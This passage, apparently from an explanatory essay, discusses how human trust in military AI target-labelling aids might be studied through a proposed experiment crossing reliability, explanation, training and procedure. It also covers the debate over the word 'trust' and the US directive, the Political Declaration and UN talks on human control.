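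The National Academies committee partly agrees. It warns that collecting and sorting the factors that affect trust may "do little to advance our understanding of trust dynamics", and calls for models of how trust changes as partners interact. It compares these to a mathematical model that uses the way couples communicate, rather than what each spouse is like, to predict how their marriages turn out.

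Konaev and colleagues are open to this criticism, since they don't rank their factors or say how large an effect each should have. But their claim that the factors are intertwined can be tested. If it is true, the benefit of an explanation should depend on something besides the explanation, such as the operator's training. If the technical answer is right, a good explanation should help all operators about equally.

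### An experiment to decide between them

Researchers could test this by varying reliability, explanation, training and procedure in the same experiment. With two versions of each, there are 16 combinations. (Ten factors would give 1,024, which is a good reason to choose a few.)

The aid would be right on either 90 or 98 per cent of tracks, and would show either a label alone or a label with the evidence for it. Crews would train either with ordinary drills or with drills that included the aid's mistakes and revealed them afterwards. The system would either fire on a track labelled hostile unless someone objected, or fire only after a crew member confirmed the label from a second source.

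Twenty crews in each combination would make 320 in total. Every comparison could use all of them, for example by comparing the 160 crews that had explanations with the 160 that didn't. If each crew judged 200 tracks, a crew with the better aid would see only four errors, but the 160 crews with that aid would see 640 in total. The researchers would also have to test the aid without a crew and crews without the aid, to find out whether the two together did better than either alone.

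The most informative result would show how explanation and training combine. The invented figures below show what share of the aid's wrong labels crews might reject.

| | Ordinary drills | Drills with errors and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40% | 45% |
| Explanation, if the technical account is right | 65% | 70% |
| Explanation, if the holistic account is right | 42% | 75% |

Crews would also have to accept correct labels as often as before, since a crew that rejected every label would score 100 per cent on rejecting incorrect ones. If explanation and training each helped by a fixed amount, whatever the level of the other, the human side would matter, but engineers and trainers could work separately. If reliability and explanation accounted for nearly all the improvement under every kind of training and procedure, the holistic account would be wrong about what matters in practice.

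The experiment could not reproduce the fear of dying or of being blamed, and it would need trained crews, who are expensive. The procedure is the easiest part to leave out of a laboratory study, but the military cases suggest that it can matter more than everything else.

### Whether to drop the word "trust"

Some critics would rather stop using the word "trust" for AI. Balis and O'Neill describe the objection that trust involves judging someone's motives, and AI has none. They cite Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, who argues that nobody needs to trust AI because engineers can build it so that people remain accountable for its failures. On this view, armed forces should ask for assurance, which is documented evidence that a system works as intended under stated conditions, or for justified confidence, which is confidence supported by such evidence.

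Balis and O'Neill apply the word "trust" to AI systems but define it without reference to motives, as having positive expectations of a system's behaviour. They also propose "continuing trustworthiness", modelled on the repeated checks that keep an aircraft certified to fly. This is close to what the critics want, and it addresses software updates, which can suddenly invalidate old test results.

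The critics are right that "trust" makes a poor target, since an army can raise it without improving the system. The word also makes it easy to ask whether a system is trustworthy without saying for what. Wood points out that the same highly lethal drone might be what a regular army at war needs but unsuitable for peacekeepers.

Assurance can't fully replace the concept of trust, though, because it concerns only the machine. A system may have excellent test results while its operators leave it switched off, as some F-16 units did with Auto-GCAS. To understand why, researchers need a term for what operators think of the system. They don't need one to judge whether a team is working well, because they can count the wrong labels that crews accept and the correct ones they reject. Justified confidence comes closer to covering both the machine and the operators' view of it but, like calibration,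 it doesn't help an operator spot a particular wrong label.

### What military policies ask for

Official policies already require more than good machines. The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Wood notes that it also requires personnel to have "an appropriate understanding of the technology" but doesn't explore how they are to get it.

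The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and dozens of other countries endorsed it. The declaration, which is not legally binding, asks states to test military AI rigorously throughout its life and to train the people who use it or approve its use, so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias. This amounts to a holistic position because it puts obligations on the organisation as well as the designer.

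Governments have also discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to work out elements of a possible agreement by 2026. The talks have centred on human judgement and control, which differ from trust. A treaty can require a person to approve each strike, but that person may approve whatever the system recommends.

Balis and O'Neill think that insisting on "meaningful human control" is no longer adequate, because AI increasingly selects the information people use to make decisions. A commander with full authority to stop an operation may see no reason to do so if software has left out a fact that would have raised doubts.

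Neither the directive's "appropriate understanding" nor the declaration's call for training includes a way to measure success. An army could measure it by planting errors in exercises that use the same software and rules as in war, then recording how many errors each crew catches, how many correct labels it rejects, and how long it takes.
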